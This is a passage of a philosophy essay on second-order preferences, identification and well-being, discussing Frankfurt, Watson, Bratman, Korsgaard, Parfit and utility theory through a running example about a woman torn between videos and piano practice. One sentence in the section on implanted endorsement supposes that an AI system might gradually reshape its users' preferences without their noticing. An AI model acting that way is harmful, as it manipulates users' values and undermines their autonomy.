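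For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, when calm and not deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life. Together with her beliefs, these values lead her to judge what to do, all things considered. She acts unfreely when something other than her values moves her to act against that judgement.

Second-order volitions still exist on this account, but they come after judgements about what is worth doing. Dana usually begins by asking what is worth doing with the evening, rather than which of her desires should move her. Once she has judged that practising is, her reasons for practising are also reasons for wanting her desire to practise to be the one that moves her.

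This explains authority better than Frankfurt's account does, because judgements about what is worth doing, unlike cravings, can be right or wrong. It also makes the regress less of a problem. Dana can reject one of her values only by relying on others, and if she rejected them all she would have no standpoint left to judge from. However, this shows only that she must have some values of her own, not that any particular value is one of them. Watson also concedes that it is hard to define valuing without circularity, and that the idea of people with coherent, articulate plans for life is partly a fiction.

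### Where the levels stop

Frankfurt's original article answered the regress by saying that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by her desire to concentrate at work has, in effect, decided that no further question remains. Watson thought this arbitrary, because a person who refuses to ask a further question hasn't answered it. And if commitment is what matters, a person can commit herself directly to practising the piano, without first forming a view about her desire to practise.

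In a later essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, Frankfurt admitted that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) explains the comparison with arithmetic that he used to clarify it. Someone adding up a column of figures could keep checking the total forever, but she can reasonably stop when her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different result from another check. Likewise, a person can stop examining a desire when she finds no conflict or doubt about it, and can then decide in its favour. Frankfurt calls this condition wholeheartedness.

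This is an improvement, because a person can now be right or wrong in thinking she has reached the stopping point. But checking a sum repeatedly is useful because it gives evidence of the correct total. If no desire is the correct one to act on, the absence of conflict shows only that her desires agree. If there is a correct desire, and which one it is depends on what is worth wanting, then Frankfurt has accepted much of Watson's view.

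Frankfurt also held that deciding in favour of one desire makes its rival external to the person. The philosopher David Velleman doubted that this is healthy. He pointed to Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but repressed the hatred. Velleman argued that the man became ill because he tried to separate himself from one of his emotions, which is close to what Frankfurt recommends. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas a person can disown a desire she is fully aware of. That is a fair answer about repression, but it does not remove Velleman's worry that someone who counts only the desires she approves of as part of herself has a flattering picture of who she is.

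Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, grants that a disowned desire still literally belongs to the person, but says it has no standing as a reason. On his view, a father who loves his son and has a sudden, inexplicable impulse to kill him does not have even a weak reason to do it. That seems right about the father, but less so about Dana. Her enjoyment of the videos seems to be some reason to watch them, even if she wishes it were not.

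By 1992, in *The Faintest Passion*, Frankfurt had come to explain identification in terms of satisfaction. A person is satisfied, in his sense, when nothing in her whole state of mind inclines her to change it. This ends the regress, because satisfaction is the absence of any such inclination and not a further act of approval that she would have to approve of in turn.

But people also stop wanting change when they are exhausted, depressed or sedated. Peeters objects that satisfaction is too weak a condition, and that it fits badly with Frankfurt's own idea of persons as active. Frankfurt may accept this consequence. In his lectures he treats identification as holding by default unless a person resists, and he counts acceptance "in weary resignation" as acceptance. On this view, if Dana gave up her struggle with the videos because she was tired of struggling, the taste would become her own.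 It is hard to believe that the taste is hers on the evening she gives up, though easier to believe ten years later.

The lectures also distinguish wanting something from caring about it. Someone who idly wants to flick away a crumb would not mind losing the desire, but someone who cares about a goal wants to keep wanting it and tries to revive the desire if it fades. Dana cares about learning her piece if she would be troubled to notice on Thursday that she no longer minded whether she learned it. Caring gives a person's desires some unity over time, which a momentary lack of conflict cannot provide.

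### Policies

The philosopher of action Michael Bratman centres his account on unity over time. In *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason* (1996), he proposes that to identify with a desire is to decide to treat it as giving a reason, and then to treat it that way in reasoning, planning and acting. He also appeals to policies, which are general intentions about what to do and how much weight to give various considerations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Watson looks at whether an action makes sense in terms of the person's values, while Bratman looks at whether her motives conform to her policies.

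Suppose Dana adopts a policy of giving no weight to her desire to watch videos before nine in the evening. Unlike a passing wish that she liked videos less, this policy settles in advance what she will do on many evenings, fits with her other plans, such as her lessons, and can't be dropped unless she reconsiders it. On Bratman's account, such policies are part of her point of view because they help make her life over many months the life of one agent. This explains the policy's authority without claiming that higher-order desires are automatically superior.

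Bratman's account also covers people whose values do not settle what to do. Dana might think a musical life and a sociable one equally good, but have a policy of favouring music. That policy gives her a reason to regard the musical life as more her own on Bratman's account, but not on Watson's.

But a policy can organise a life and still feel alien to the person who follows it. A man might work every Saturday for thirty years under a rule he adopted to please his father. The rule gives his life continuity, yet each time he applies it he feels he is obeying someone else. Bratman could require that the man be satisfied with his policy, but then he faces the earlier problem that satisfaction may be only resignation. If he required instead that the man think the policy good, his account would again depend on values.

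### An endorsement that someone else implanted

All these accounts describe how a person's attitudes fit together, but someone else might have made them fit. Suppose a stranger alters Dana's brain while she sleeps, and she wakes up approving of her taste for videos. She wants this taste to motivate her, believes that an amusing life is a good one, plans her evenings around videos and feels no restlessness.

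Watson raised a similar case in the introduction to his 1982 collection. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them to be content, might well have second-order volitions that govern what they do. Watson wrote that Frankfurt's theory explains what is wrong with compulsion but not what is wrong with brainwashing. The problem applies equally to Watson's own theory, as he noted in a footnote, because a conditioner could implant values as easily as volitions.

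Frankfurt accepts the result. He says that if someone deliberately turned a willing addict into an addict, both may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He compares them to two people who, unaware of each other, flick separate switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would turn on the light. In his lectures he rejects Aristotle's idea that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to produce them. Frankfurt thinks people become responsible by taking responsibility for the attitudes they find in themselves, wherever those attitudes came from.

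He has a good reason for saying so. Nobody chooses her upbringing, so a rule that disqualified every desire with an outside cause would leave people with no desires of their own. But this shows only that an outside cause is not enough to disqualify a desire. Some kinds of outside cause still could. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts structural theories, such as Frankfurt's and Bratman's, with procedural ones that Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele have defended. Procedural theorists ask how a person came to have her attitudes. A friend who talks Dana into enjoying her videos, unlike the stranger, gives her a chance to object, and to change her mind later if the arguments turn out to be bad.

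Her history has to matter, whatever she now thinks of it. Telling her what happened and asking whether she minds is not enough to show that the desire is her own, because a stranger who could implant approval could also implant indifference to where it came from.

Bratman's account gives a partial answer. On the first morning, Dana's new policies have no connection with the plans she had the night before. But after a year they will have many connections of their own. A gradual change, of the kind an AI system might produce in its users, could happen without breaking any connections.

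Frankfurt may be right that the altered Dana is responsible for what she now does. Even so, her approval is not good evidence of what she wanted before anyone interfered. These two issues are easy to confuse, and a friend who wanted to help her would need to consider both.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim means stealing from the woman who owns him. He feels guilty, decides to turn Jim in and sets off in a canoe to do it. When two armed men hunting runaways ask who is on the raft, Huck finds he cannot tell them. He lies, Jim stays free, and Huck concludes that he is weak and bad.

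Huck wanted his conscience to move him, but his sympathy for Jim moved him instead. In his 1971 article, Frankfurt says that people like this, who act from kindness when they intend to be nasty, violate their own higher-order desires. On his early account, then, the sympathy is not Huck's own. Watson's account gives the same answer if what Huck believes about helping Jim is part of what he values. Yet to many readers the sympathy seems more truly Huck's than the rules he learned at home. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit for what he does. In her view, he protects Jim because Jim is a fellow human being, which is a good reason even though Huck does not recognise it as one.

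Watson might reply that Huck's conscience is not a value. He says that wanting something merely because of one's upbringing is not the same as valuing it, and gives the example of people who still have an ingrained aversion to divorce although they see no justification for staying married. But those people have judged against their aversion. Huck has made no such judgement about his conscience, and he never works out that slavery is wrong. To dismiss his conscience as mere upbringing, Watson would have to appeal to what Huck would think if he reflected better. That may be the right approach, but it relies on values that Huck does not yet have.

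Bratman's account does no better with this scene. Huck afterwards adopts a policy of doing whatever comes handiest and no longer worrying about right and wrong. But the policy comes too late to explain why he protected Jim, and it gives Jim's freedom no particular weight.

Later in the book Huck writes a letter that would return Jim to slavery, then tears it up and declares that he will go to hell. He has now committed himself to helping Jim, though he still believes it is wicked. This episode supports Frankfurt against Watson, because Huck seems to identify with helping Jim without judging it to be good. Earlier, on the river, he had neither committed himself to helping Jim nor judged it to be good.

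A defender of any of these theories could say that Huck acted well on the river but did not govern himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) observes that a person can govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong. If those two abilities are separate, someone might also do right without governing himself. This defence is reasonable, but identification would then explain who controls an action, and no longer which of a person's desires show what matters to him.

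### Whether identification needs a higher level

On Agnieszka Jaworska's view of caring, the sympathy can count as Huck's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that caring combines many separate emotions into a complex structure, and that this is a sufficient basis for being a self. Huck enjoys Jim's company, is ashamed after playing a cruel trick on him, and cannot bear to see him caught. These emotions fit together, and all of them are about Jim. Huck need not have any attitude towards his own desires. Frankfurt's notion of caring also requires wanting to go on wanting, and on the river Huck would gladly have been rid of his sympathy.

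Some critics reject the search for a part of the self that is in charge. Whittingham, in a thesis on personal autonomy, calls theories that privilege certain aspects of the self "hierarchical" and proposes a "horizontal" account instead. Watson's theory doesn't sort desires into levels, but it would still count as hierarchical in her sense because it privileges a person's evaluations over their appetites. Huck's case is a reason to be wary of any such privilege. But the squash player's urge to hit his opponent surely has less claim to be his own than his horror at the idea, which is a reason not to abandon the privilege altogether.

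Watson was right that identification does not require a higher-order desire. A person can make an action her own by judging it worthwhile, or by caring about someone it helps, without considering her desires. Frankfurt moved partway towards this view when he appealed to satisfaction, which is not a further desire.

Meta-preferences still matter, because some of what people value concerns their own wants. Watson himself remarks that people would feel a loss if they lived on tasteless capsules and never felt hungry again. They value having an appetite as well as eating. Dana may likewise value not feeling drawn to videos, even on an evening when she has nothing better to do.

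But that wish has to pass the same tests as any other. Perhaps Dana picked it up from a parent who sneered at television, and when she thinks about it calmly she finds no good reason for it. She doesn't care about it and would be relieved if it went away. In that case the wish isn't truly her own, but her taste for videos is.

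## Does endorsing a preference make it worth satisfying?

A preference can be a person's own and still be bad for her to satisfy. On Frankfurt's account, the addict who is delighted with his craving owns it, even if the drug is ruining him. Similarly, even if Dana's wish to lose her taste for videos is fully her own, her life might go better with the videos in it.

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of one of her own preferences after considering it. Her approval could be evidence of what is good for her, in which case it can be mistaken, and what is good for her doesn't depend on it. Or it could constitute her good, meaning that satisfying the preference is good for her because she approves of it. Defenders of the first view have to say what approval is evidence of, while defenders of the second have to explain how she could ever approve of the wrong thing.

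### Wanting to want

In *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published 1989), David Lewis tries to define value in terms of approval. He starts from a schematic definition: something of the right kind is a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. He then has to say what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. Treating valuing as believing a thing good would make the definition circular, and treating it as simply desiring the thing would mean that Dana values whatever tempts her. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that the ideal conditions in the definition are those of imaginative acquaintance, so a person must vividly imagine the thing and not just know facts about it. Who counts as "we" depends on how widely people share these dispositions. If no one else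 shares hers, someone who calls a thing valuable speaks only for herself.

To apply the test, Dana would imagine many evenings of videos in full, including the laughing and the lost sleep, and see whether she then wanted to want them. What she says at breakfast after a late night doesn't settle the question, because she may be picturing evenings without videos as calm and forgetting that they would sometimes be dull. Lewis can therefore explain how people get their own values wrong, but only because he treats approval under ideal conditions as decisive, which leaves Dana's actual approval as just evidence.

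Nolan credits Lewis's theory with linking value to motivation. Someone who does not desire a valuable thing would, in the right conditions, at least want to desire it, and if she came to desire it, she would pursue it. The theory also requires no facts beyond psychological ones. But Lewis admits that it comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if people had been differently disposed.

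Gilbert Harman objected that a person can want a desire merely because having it is useful. Suppose Dana's colleagues talk about football every lunch break, and she wants to become a fan so that lunch will be less lonely. She wants to want the local team to win, and imagining a win in detail does not change this. Lewis's definition implies that she values the team's winning, but she really values only the company.

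Lewis's defenders could count only the second-order desires that a person holds for their own sake. That would exclude the football example, but it may exclude too much. If Dana wants to love practising because she thinks it is worth loving, she does not want that love purely for its own sake either. Her reason is about practising itself, whereas the reason for wanting to love football is about the effects of being a fan. This distinction seems right, but it relies on the idea of something being worth loving, which is what Lewis set out to explain.

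*Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith 1989), written for the same symposium, raises a different difficulty. Smith says he finds constant grinning annoying but does not care whether he goes on finding it annoying, and would give up the dislike if someone offered him a method and a motive. Caring about justice seems different, perhaps because he would also dislike himself if he stopped. Smith thinks this extra attitude does not explain the difference, because a version of him who cared only for himself could equally dislike the actual Smith for caring about justice. He concludes that values need reasons behind them, meaning principles that anyone who deliberated well would follow. Lewis thought that calling this "rational necessity" only juggled terms.

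Smith was writing about morality, where people want to say that someone indifferent to justice has made a mistake. What is good for a person can be more arbitrary, and Dana needs no justification for liking the piano more than the cello. But Smith's symmetry argument still applies to her. She may come to approve of giving up videos or of continuing to watch them, depending on which she does, so her approval cannot show which life is better for her.

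### Could this desire be a law?

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard uses endorsement to explain when a desire gives someone a reason to act. She thinks other animals attend to the world and are moved directly by their desires, while people can also attend to the desires themselves. Once Dana notices that she is drawn to her phone, she can ask whether that pull is a reason to pick it up, and while she is asking, the pull alone doesn't determine what she does. For Korsgaard, calling a desire a reason means that it has passed this sort of scrutiny.

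Scrutiny needs a standard, and if the standard were a further desire, Dana could ask the same question about that desire. Korsgaard takes her standard from Kant. A person considers her maxim, which combines an act with its purpose, and asks whether she could will it as a law. Korsgaard's examples are three maxims from Plato. A man may keep his own weapon because he wants it. It would be wrong to keep a friend's weapon for that reason, but he may keep it because the friend has gone mad and might hurt someone. The second maxim shares its purpose with the first and its act with the third, so the fault must lie in how the act and purpose are combined. Likewise, watching videos to rest after a long shift might pass the test, while watching the same videos to put off calling a sick friend might not.

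In Korsgaard's account, what a person can will as a law depends on her practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. Most people have several, such as friend, parent or member of a religion. A person's reasons express these identities, and her obligations come from what they forbid. For example, people can say that a psychiatrist does not reveal her patients' confidences as a plain fact about psychiatrists, without adding an "ought". Even someone who follows every passing desire has an identity, as the slave of her passions, and so has adopted a principle. Korsgaard concludes that a reflective person can behave like one of Frankfurt's wantons but cannot be one.

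She also argues that endorsing one's dispositions in general is not enough. In her example, a lawyer disapproves of injustice because unjust acts usually do harm. The lawyer finds a later will that would take a fortune away from medical research and give it to a nephew who would spend it on beer and comic books. She could destroy the will in secret and, as far as she can see, do only good. Her general approval of justice gives her no reason she can accept for being just in this case. People therefore have to reflect on particular motives too. Similarly, Dana's wish to be rid of her taste for videos does not settle whether she should watch one tonight with a friend who needs cheering up.

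So far, Korsgaard's argument shows that a reflective person must have some practical identity, but not which one. A knight may be right that refusing a duel would destroy the self he values. Korsgaard accepts this element of relativism and tries to limit it, partly by observing that some ways of thinking of oneself are healthier than others. She then argues that people must also value their own humanity. But even if endorsement turns the knight's desire to fight into a reason, he may die young by acting on it. Korsgaard's test concerns what a person has reason to do from their own point of view, and a further argument is needed to show that doing it makes their life go well.

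### A drug every morning

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines someone being offered an addictive drug. If she takes it, she will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but the desire becomes very painful if she doesn't satisfy it within an hour. She will always have enough of the drug, and the rest of her day will be unchanged.

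Parfit thinks she would refuse, and that if someone addicted her anyway she would always regret it. But neither the refusal nor the regret need be very strong. She might just dislike the idea of being addicted and find it a nuisance to carry the drug around. A summative theory measures how well a life goes by adding up fulfilled desires according to their strength and subtracting unfulfilled ones, so it can imply that the addiction makes her life better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each fulfilled morning desire adds 8 points and each day of regret subtracts 1. After a year, the injections have added 2,920 points and the regret has subtracted 365, leaving her 2,555 points better off. Parfit finds this implausible, since all she has gained is a series of cravings and their removal.

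Parfit argues that we cannot repair the theory by ignoring every desire that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in agony strongly wants not to be in that state. She would also prefer not to have this desire, because if she did not mind the state, it would not be painful. A theory that ignored her desire would therefore imply that agony is not bad for her. For the same reason, Dana's wish not to want videos cannot by itself cancel whatever good she gets from them.

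Parfit prefers to count only global preferences, which are about some part of one's life considered as a whole, or about one's whole life. The addict would globally prefer a life without the drug, so on this view the drug makes her life worse. Parfit ignores her desire for the drug each morning because she already considered those desires in forming her global preference. That is a good reason when it is true. But if Dana decided against a life with videos after reading a scolding article, and never thought about how much they relax her, her global preference would not reflect her enjoyment.

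Global preferences are easy to mistake for meta-preferences. The addict's preference is about a life that contains a certain desire, so it could be both. But someone who wants to spend her thirties by the sea has a global preference that is not about her desires. In Parfit's other example, which involves no unwanted desires, he compares fifty superb years with an endless life in which each day is barely worth living. The small daily satisfactions of the endless life would eventually add up to more, yet he would choose the fifty years and thinks they would be better for him. If he is right, a global preference gets its authority from how much of a life it covers. Preferences about a whole life and preferences about its parts do form a hierarchy, but a different one from desires about desires.

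Parfit also explains why being glad afterwards is a poor test. In his example, he can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he would not regret either choice. If a lack of regret showed that an evening was better, each evening would be better than the other, which is impossible. So he compares what he would prefer in each case, and how strongly. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed at home, the evening at home would be better.

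If Dana would approve of the result whether videos were given up or kept, the same comparison could sometimes break the tie. It would not always be reliable, since people who have made a great sacrifice can have a motive to be very glad about it.

### Asking a better-informed self

Since people often form preferences without knowing enough, many philosophers have defined a person's good by what she would want if she knew more. Richard Brandt called a desire irrational if the person would lose it after clear and repeated attention to the facts. Peter Railton's version uses a meta-preference. Shemmer (2011) states it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*: something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. Philosophers often call this informed self an ideal adviser.

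Such theories are meant to correct people's mistakes without imposing someone else's standards on them. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) gives this as part of their appeal, since a person might not care about a "good" unconnected to her own motives. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition, that the goals we use to judge someone's life should not be completely alien to her own.

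But the more an adviser knows, the less she may have in common with the person she advises. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices such as a religious life or a secular one, and a life in the arts or in business. A person will come to value some of what her chosen life contains, so it is hard to compare the desires of the different people she would become. According to Norlin's (1995) review of the article, one of Rosati's objections starts from the claim that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. An adviser who knew what it is like to be a concert pianist might find Dana's little piece too trivial to bother with, but Dana could reasonably reply that she is the one who has to live her life.

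Railton's wording helps here because it concerns what the adviser would want Dana to want, not what the adviser would want for herself. An expert skier can recommend the nursery slope to a beginner. The skier was once a beginner herself, but nobody has ever known everything about all her possible lives, so how Dana's adviser would feel towards the person she used to be is harder to predict.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. One problem is that knowing what some lives are like requires not knowing about others. An adviser who remembers city life cannot experience a remote village as someone does who has never thought of leaving it. If she lived the two lives in turn, her memory of the first would alter her experience of the second. If she forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all her memories at the end, she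 would have to compare the lives from a single point of view, which might not be Dana's.

Shemmer finds a further limit in Railton's formula. The adviser cannot want Dana to want something that it would be irrational for her to want, so the adviser must have in mind a way Dana could rationally acquire the desire. That depends on what information the adviser could reliably convey to her. Suppose Dana would love playing the viola, but nothing she could learn now would give her a reason to think so. Then the adviser cannot reasonably want her to want to play it, although playing it might be very good for her.

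These objections weaken the claim that an adviser's wishes constitute a person's good more than the claim that they are evidence of it. *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum post that discusses Sobel's article in relation to extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more), distinguishes the two claims. Most philosophers who idealise people's responses think those responses make something valuable, rather than track a value that exists independently. Such a theory needs the adviser to give a definite answer, and there may be none if no single adviser could know every life. An adviser who is only a source of evidence doesn't need to know every life. Dana learns something by asking a friend who gave up videos last year, even though the friend is not omniscient.

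The philosopher David Enoch has also asked why anyone who thinks that responses make things valuable should idealise those responses. It makes sense to prefer the report of a witness who stood close to an accident, because the accident happened independently of the report. If Dana's wanting something is what makes it good for her, it is less obvious why her informed desire should count and her actual one should not. One answer is that people already care about not being mistaken, so an uninformed desire is defective by their own standards. That seems true of Dana's desire to practise scales, which depends on a belief about her left hand, but it is less clear for a taste that depends on no belief.

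### Learning to like what one can get

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone has it because her options are limited, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it at a higher level if she reflected on it, even if she has never done so.

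Suppose Dana injures her hand and can no longer play. Over a year she loses interest in playing and becomes an attentive listener. She might well approve of this change if she considered it, and it would be harsh to call her irrational for no longer wanting what she cannot have. A rule that dismissed every adaptive preference would reject much of what people call coming to terms with something.

However, endorsement can also adapt to a person's circumstances. Suppose a woman lives in a town where respectable women do not perform in public. She plays music well but has no wish to perform, and on reflection she approves of this because she thinks a modest woman would not want to. She satisfies Bruckner's condition, and she may also pass Korsgaard's test if modesty is central to how she values herself. We could instead ask what she would approve of if she had grown up elsewhere, but then we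 would again have to decide which informed version of her should speak for her.

Bruckner's claim is plausible for both women as a claim about rationality. The musician's preference fits her beliefs and the rest of what she wants. But that doesn't show that she is as well off as she would be in a town that let her perform. Her approval is weak evidence of this, because living in the town would probably have led her to approve whether or not performing would have been good for her. Dana's approval is stronger evidence if nobody pressed her to give it and she remembers clearly what playing was like.

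It might help to judge a set of values by whether people flourish when they live by them, an outside check that Bernard Williams proposed. Korsgaard, discussing his proposal, remarks that a society in which girls wish passionately that they had been born boys seems to be suffering from its values. Such a wish is better evidence than contentment would be, because it persists despite heavy pressure to be content. But people who use Williams's check need a view of what flourishing is, and so they must rely on a standard that does not come from the approval of the people whose values they are judging.

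### What the wish gives Dana a reason to do

Suppose Dana's wish is informed, unpressured and her own. On Bruckner's view, set out in a 2011 paper on second-order preferences and instrumental rationality, it still should not overrule her taste for videos this evening, or even add weight to the case for practising. Instrumental rationality is about choosing well given what one wants. He thinks second-order preferences matter to it only when judging actions that would change or maintain the person's first-order preferences, not actions that aim at ordinary ends.

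On this view, the wish gives Dana no extra reason to practise tonight if practising would leave her tastes unchanged. It does give her a reason to delete the app if a month without videos would weaken her taste for them, and she can weigh that reason against her enjoyment, her sleep and everything else she wants. If every evening of watching makes the taste a little stronger, the wish also gives her a reason to skip the videos tonight. Bruckner therefore treats a second-order preference as one more item in the person's ordinary ranking, with no special status.

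A. C. W. Bethel supports this with the example of a man who wants a Porsche but wishes he didn't. On reflection, the man may conclude that he should get rid of the wish not to want it, because it is spoiling his fun. If second-order preferences always took priority, he could not reasonably conclude this. Watson's point that a desire about a desire is just one more competing desire supports the same view.

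Bruckner's argument works better for preferences about which desires to have than for preferences about which desires to act on. If Dana wants to act on her desire to practise, practising tonight out of that desire gives her something she wants, even if it changes none of her tastes. This would give her an additional reason to practise, though not necessarily a decisive one.

Bruckner distinguishes a mere second-order preference from a fully reflective judgement about a first-order preference. This allows him to say that endorsement can make an adaptive preference rational while denying that second-order preferences have any special force. Dana might wish in passing that she had no taste for videos, as someone wishes for longer legs, or she might have thought about it carefully and judged that she would be better off without it. The careful judgement is a better guide because more thought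 went into it.

### Can informed approval be wrong?

John Rawls imagined a man whose greatest wish is to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns. In Parfit's version, the man knows that he could do important work in applied mathematics and still prefers counting grass. If a person's good is whatever he would prefer when fully informed, counting grass may be the best life for this man. Parfit's more offensive case is someone who would most prefer to spend his life secretly causing as much pain as he can. Parfit reports that Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what that person would want with full foresight, but gave up the idea because even informed desires might be irrational.

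A defender could accept both results and say that the grass-counter has a good, if odd, life, and that the torturer's life is good for him, though terrible for everyone else. The claim about the grass-counter is easier to accept. Parfit thinks the theory can't be defended by saying that real people never want such things, because anyone who agrees that the imaginary man would be wrong about his own good has already rejected it.

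Parfit discusses a rival view, the objective list theory, on which some things, such as knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them. On this view, endorsing a preference can still be evidence that satisfying it is good for the person. Dana knows better than anyone how practising and watching affect her, so her considered approval usually deserves weight. It deserves more if she formed it with both activities clearly in mind and would still hold it whichever way her life went. Parfit's drug case is compatible with this view, since the addict's global preference might make the drug bad for her or might only show that it is. Korsgaard argues that endorsement constitutes a reason, which is different from constituting a person's good.

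Parfit also considers a view that combines the theories, on which it is best for someone to have things that are worth having and to want them. Endorsement would then be part of a person's good, but it would not be enough to make something good on its own. This fits the piano example well. Learning the piece may be worth more to Dana because she approves of wanting to learn it, but her approval could not make a lifetime of counting grass worth as much.

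## Could one ordinary utility function capture all of this?

Dana enjoys the videos, wishes she didn't, and wants to have learned the piece by practising it. An economist might accept all of this and still see no need for levels. Whatever Dana cares about, she ends up preferring some evenings to others, and a utility function only has to record those preferences. Kenneth Arrow took this approach in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), where he assumed that people rank the alternatives by whatever standards they think relevant. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a similar view in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), arguing that a preference in economics is, and should be, a comparison that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. Dana's meta-preference would then be one influence on her ranking, alongside her enjoyment and her need for sleep.

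### Putting everything into the outcome

Whether this works depends on how one describes the outcomes. If the only outcomes are "videos" and "practice", a utility function has nowhere to record that Dana would rather not want the videos. So suppose that each outcome includes what she wants as well as what she does. With invented numbers, her utilities might be:

| | She wants videos | She wants to practise |
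|---|---|---|
| She watches videos | 3 | 0 |
| She practises | 1 | 5 |

Tonight she has a taste for videos, so she compares the two numbers in the first column and watches. Her best evening with that taste is worth 3, but her best evening with a taste for practice would be worth 5, so she would like to change her taste. A single utility function represents both her choice to watch and her wish to change, without contradiction.

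The same method covers process preferences. Playing the piece after 20 evenings of practice and playing it on a piano that silently corrects wrong notes are different outcomes, even if they sound alike. The students who built fewer Lego figures when an experimenter took their figures apart could have a utility function that gives a higher number to a figure that stays whole. An outcome can even include everything that led up to it, as in AI systems whose reward functions depend on history.

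A utility function exists when there are finitely many outcomes and the person's ranking of them is complete and transitive. We can construct one by giving each outcome a number equal to how many outcomes, including itself, she ranks no higher than it. If she prefers A to B, she also ranks A at least as high as every outcome that counts toward B's number. A itself counts toward A's number but not B's, so A gets the larger number.

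When outcomes vary smoothly, as hours of sleep do, the ranking also has to be continuous. This means if she prefers A to B, she also prefers any outcome close enough to A over any outcome close enough to B. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s that, under mild conditions on the set of outcomes, every complete, transitive and continuous ranking has a utility function. His proof does not depend on what the outcomes describe, so they can include wants and memories as well as goods.

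Continuity does exclude one kind of hierarchy. Suppose Dana gives absolute priority to being free of the pull of the videos, so that the slightest reduction in the pull outweighs any amount of fun. If pull and fun both vary smoothly, no utility function can represent her ranking. Each level of pull would need its own interval of numbers, running from the dullest evening at that level to the most enjoyable, with no overlap between intervals. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But there are more levels of pull than there are fractions, so the levels cannot all have separate intervals.

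This result gives little support to the idea that human values have levels. Dana would surely put up with a faint pull for a wonderful evening. Even if she wouldn't, she can probably distinguish only a limited number of degrees of pull. If freedom from the pull comes in ten grades and fun in whole numbers from 0 to 99, the function 100 × freedom + fun gives freedom absolute priority.

Completeness is the more doubtful assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people often do not need complete preferences, since someone who knows which of five objects she likes best can choose it without ranking the other four. Dana might be unable to say whether a dull evening free of the pull is better than an amusing evening spent under it. An economist who gives her an all-things-considered ranking assumes that she has already settled such conflicts. If she has not, a function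 that assigns numbers to both evenings implies a ranking she does not have. But a two-level theory would have to leave the same gap, so incompleteness is no evidence for levels either.

### What the flat function costs

A utility function over sufficiently detailed outcomes can fit almost anything a person does. Suppose Dana chooses videos over practice on Monday, practice over ironing on Tuesday, and ironing over videos on Wednesday. If there are only three outcomes, these choices form a cycle, so no utility function fits them. But an economist could relabel Monday's outcome "videos when the alternative was practice" and Wednesday's "ironing when the alternative was videos". Doing this for every choice removes the cycle, because no outcome appears twice. A utility function now fits, but one would have fitted any other three choices equally well, and it doesn't help predict what Dana will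 do on Thursday.

*What We Choose, What We Prefer*, an article in the journal *Synthese*, therefore requires any account of what people choose to allow for violations of the axioms of rational choice, because the theory would be useless for many purposes if nobody could violate them. John Broome had proposed a suitable limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991), under which two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It is surely not irrational to care whether you long for your phone while playing the piano, so the four evenings in the table count as four outcomes. The relabelled evenings count as different only if it is reasonable for Dana to mind what she turned down. The rule seems right, but applying it requires a judgement about what is worth caring about, and the axioms do not supply one.

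The other drawback of a flat function is that it gives little information about what Dana would want if her preferences changed. The table contains her present opinion of having a taste for practice, but not the opinions she would hold once she had it. She might come to despise the videos or hardly think of them, and either would be compatible with every number in the table.

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?!*, observe that rational choice theorists usually take preferences as fixed and explain little about their origin. In their model, a person's preferences depend on which properties of the options motivate her, and they can change when a new property becomes salient. Suppose Dana and her neighbour rank the same ways of spending an evening in the same order, Dana because she wants to master something and her neighbour because he wants an hour away from screens.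 The same utility function could represent both rankings, but nobody could predict from it that the two would disagree about a piano course on a tablet.

Some economists would deny that Dana's tastes need to change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker advise treating tastes as stable and looking for changes in prices or incomes instead. They suggest that a person who spends time on music becomes better at appreciating it, so she enjoys later hours more although her taste is the same. Dana's wish to want practice might then be a wish for more of this skill. This explains her feelings about the piano reasonably well. It works less well for the videos, because she wishes she enjoyed them less, which is odd if she cares only about how much enjoyment she gets.

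### Sen's rankings of rankings

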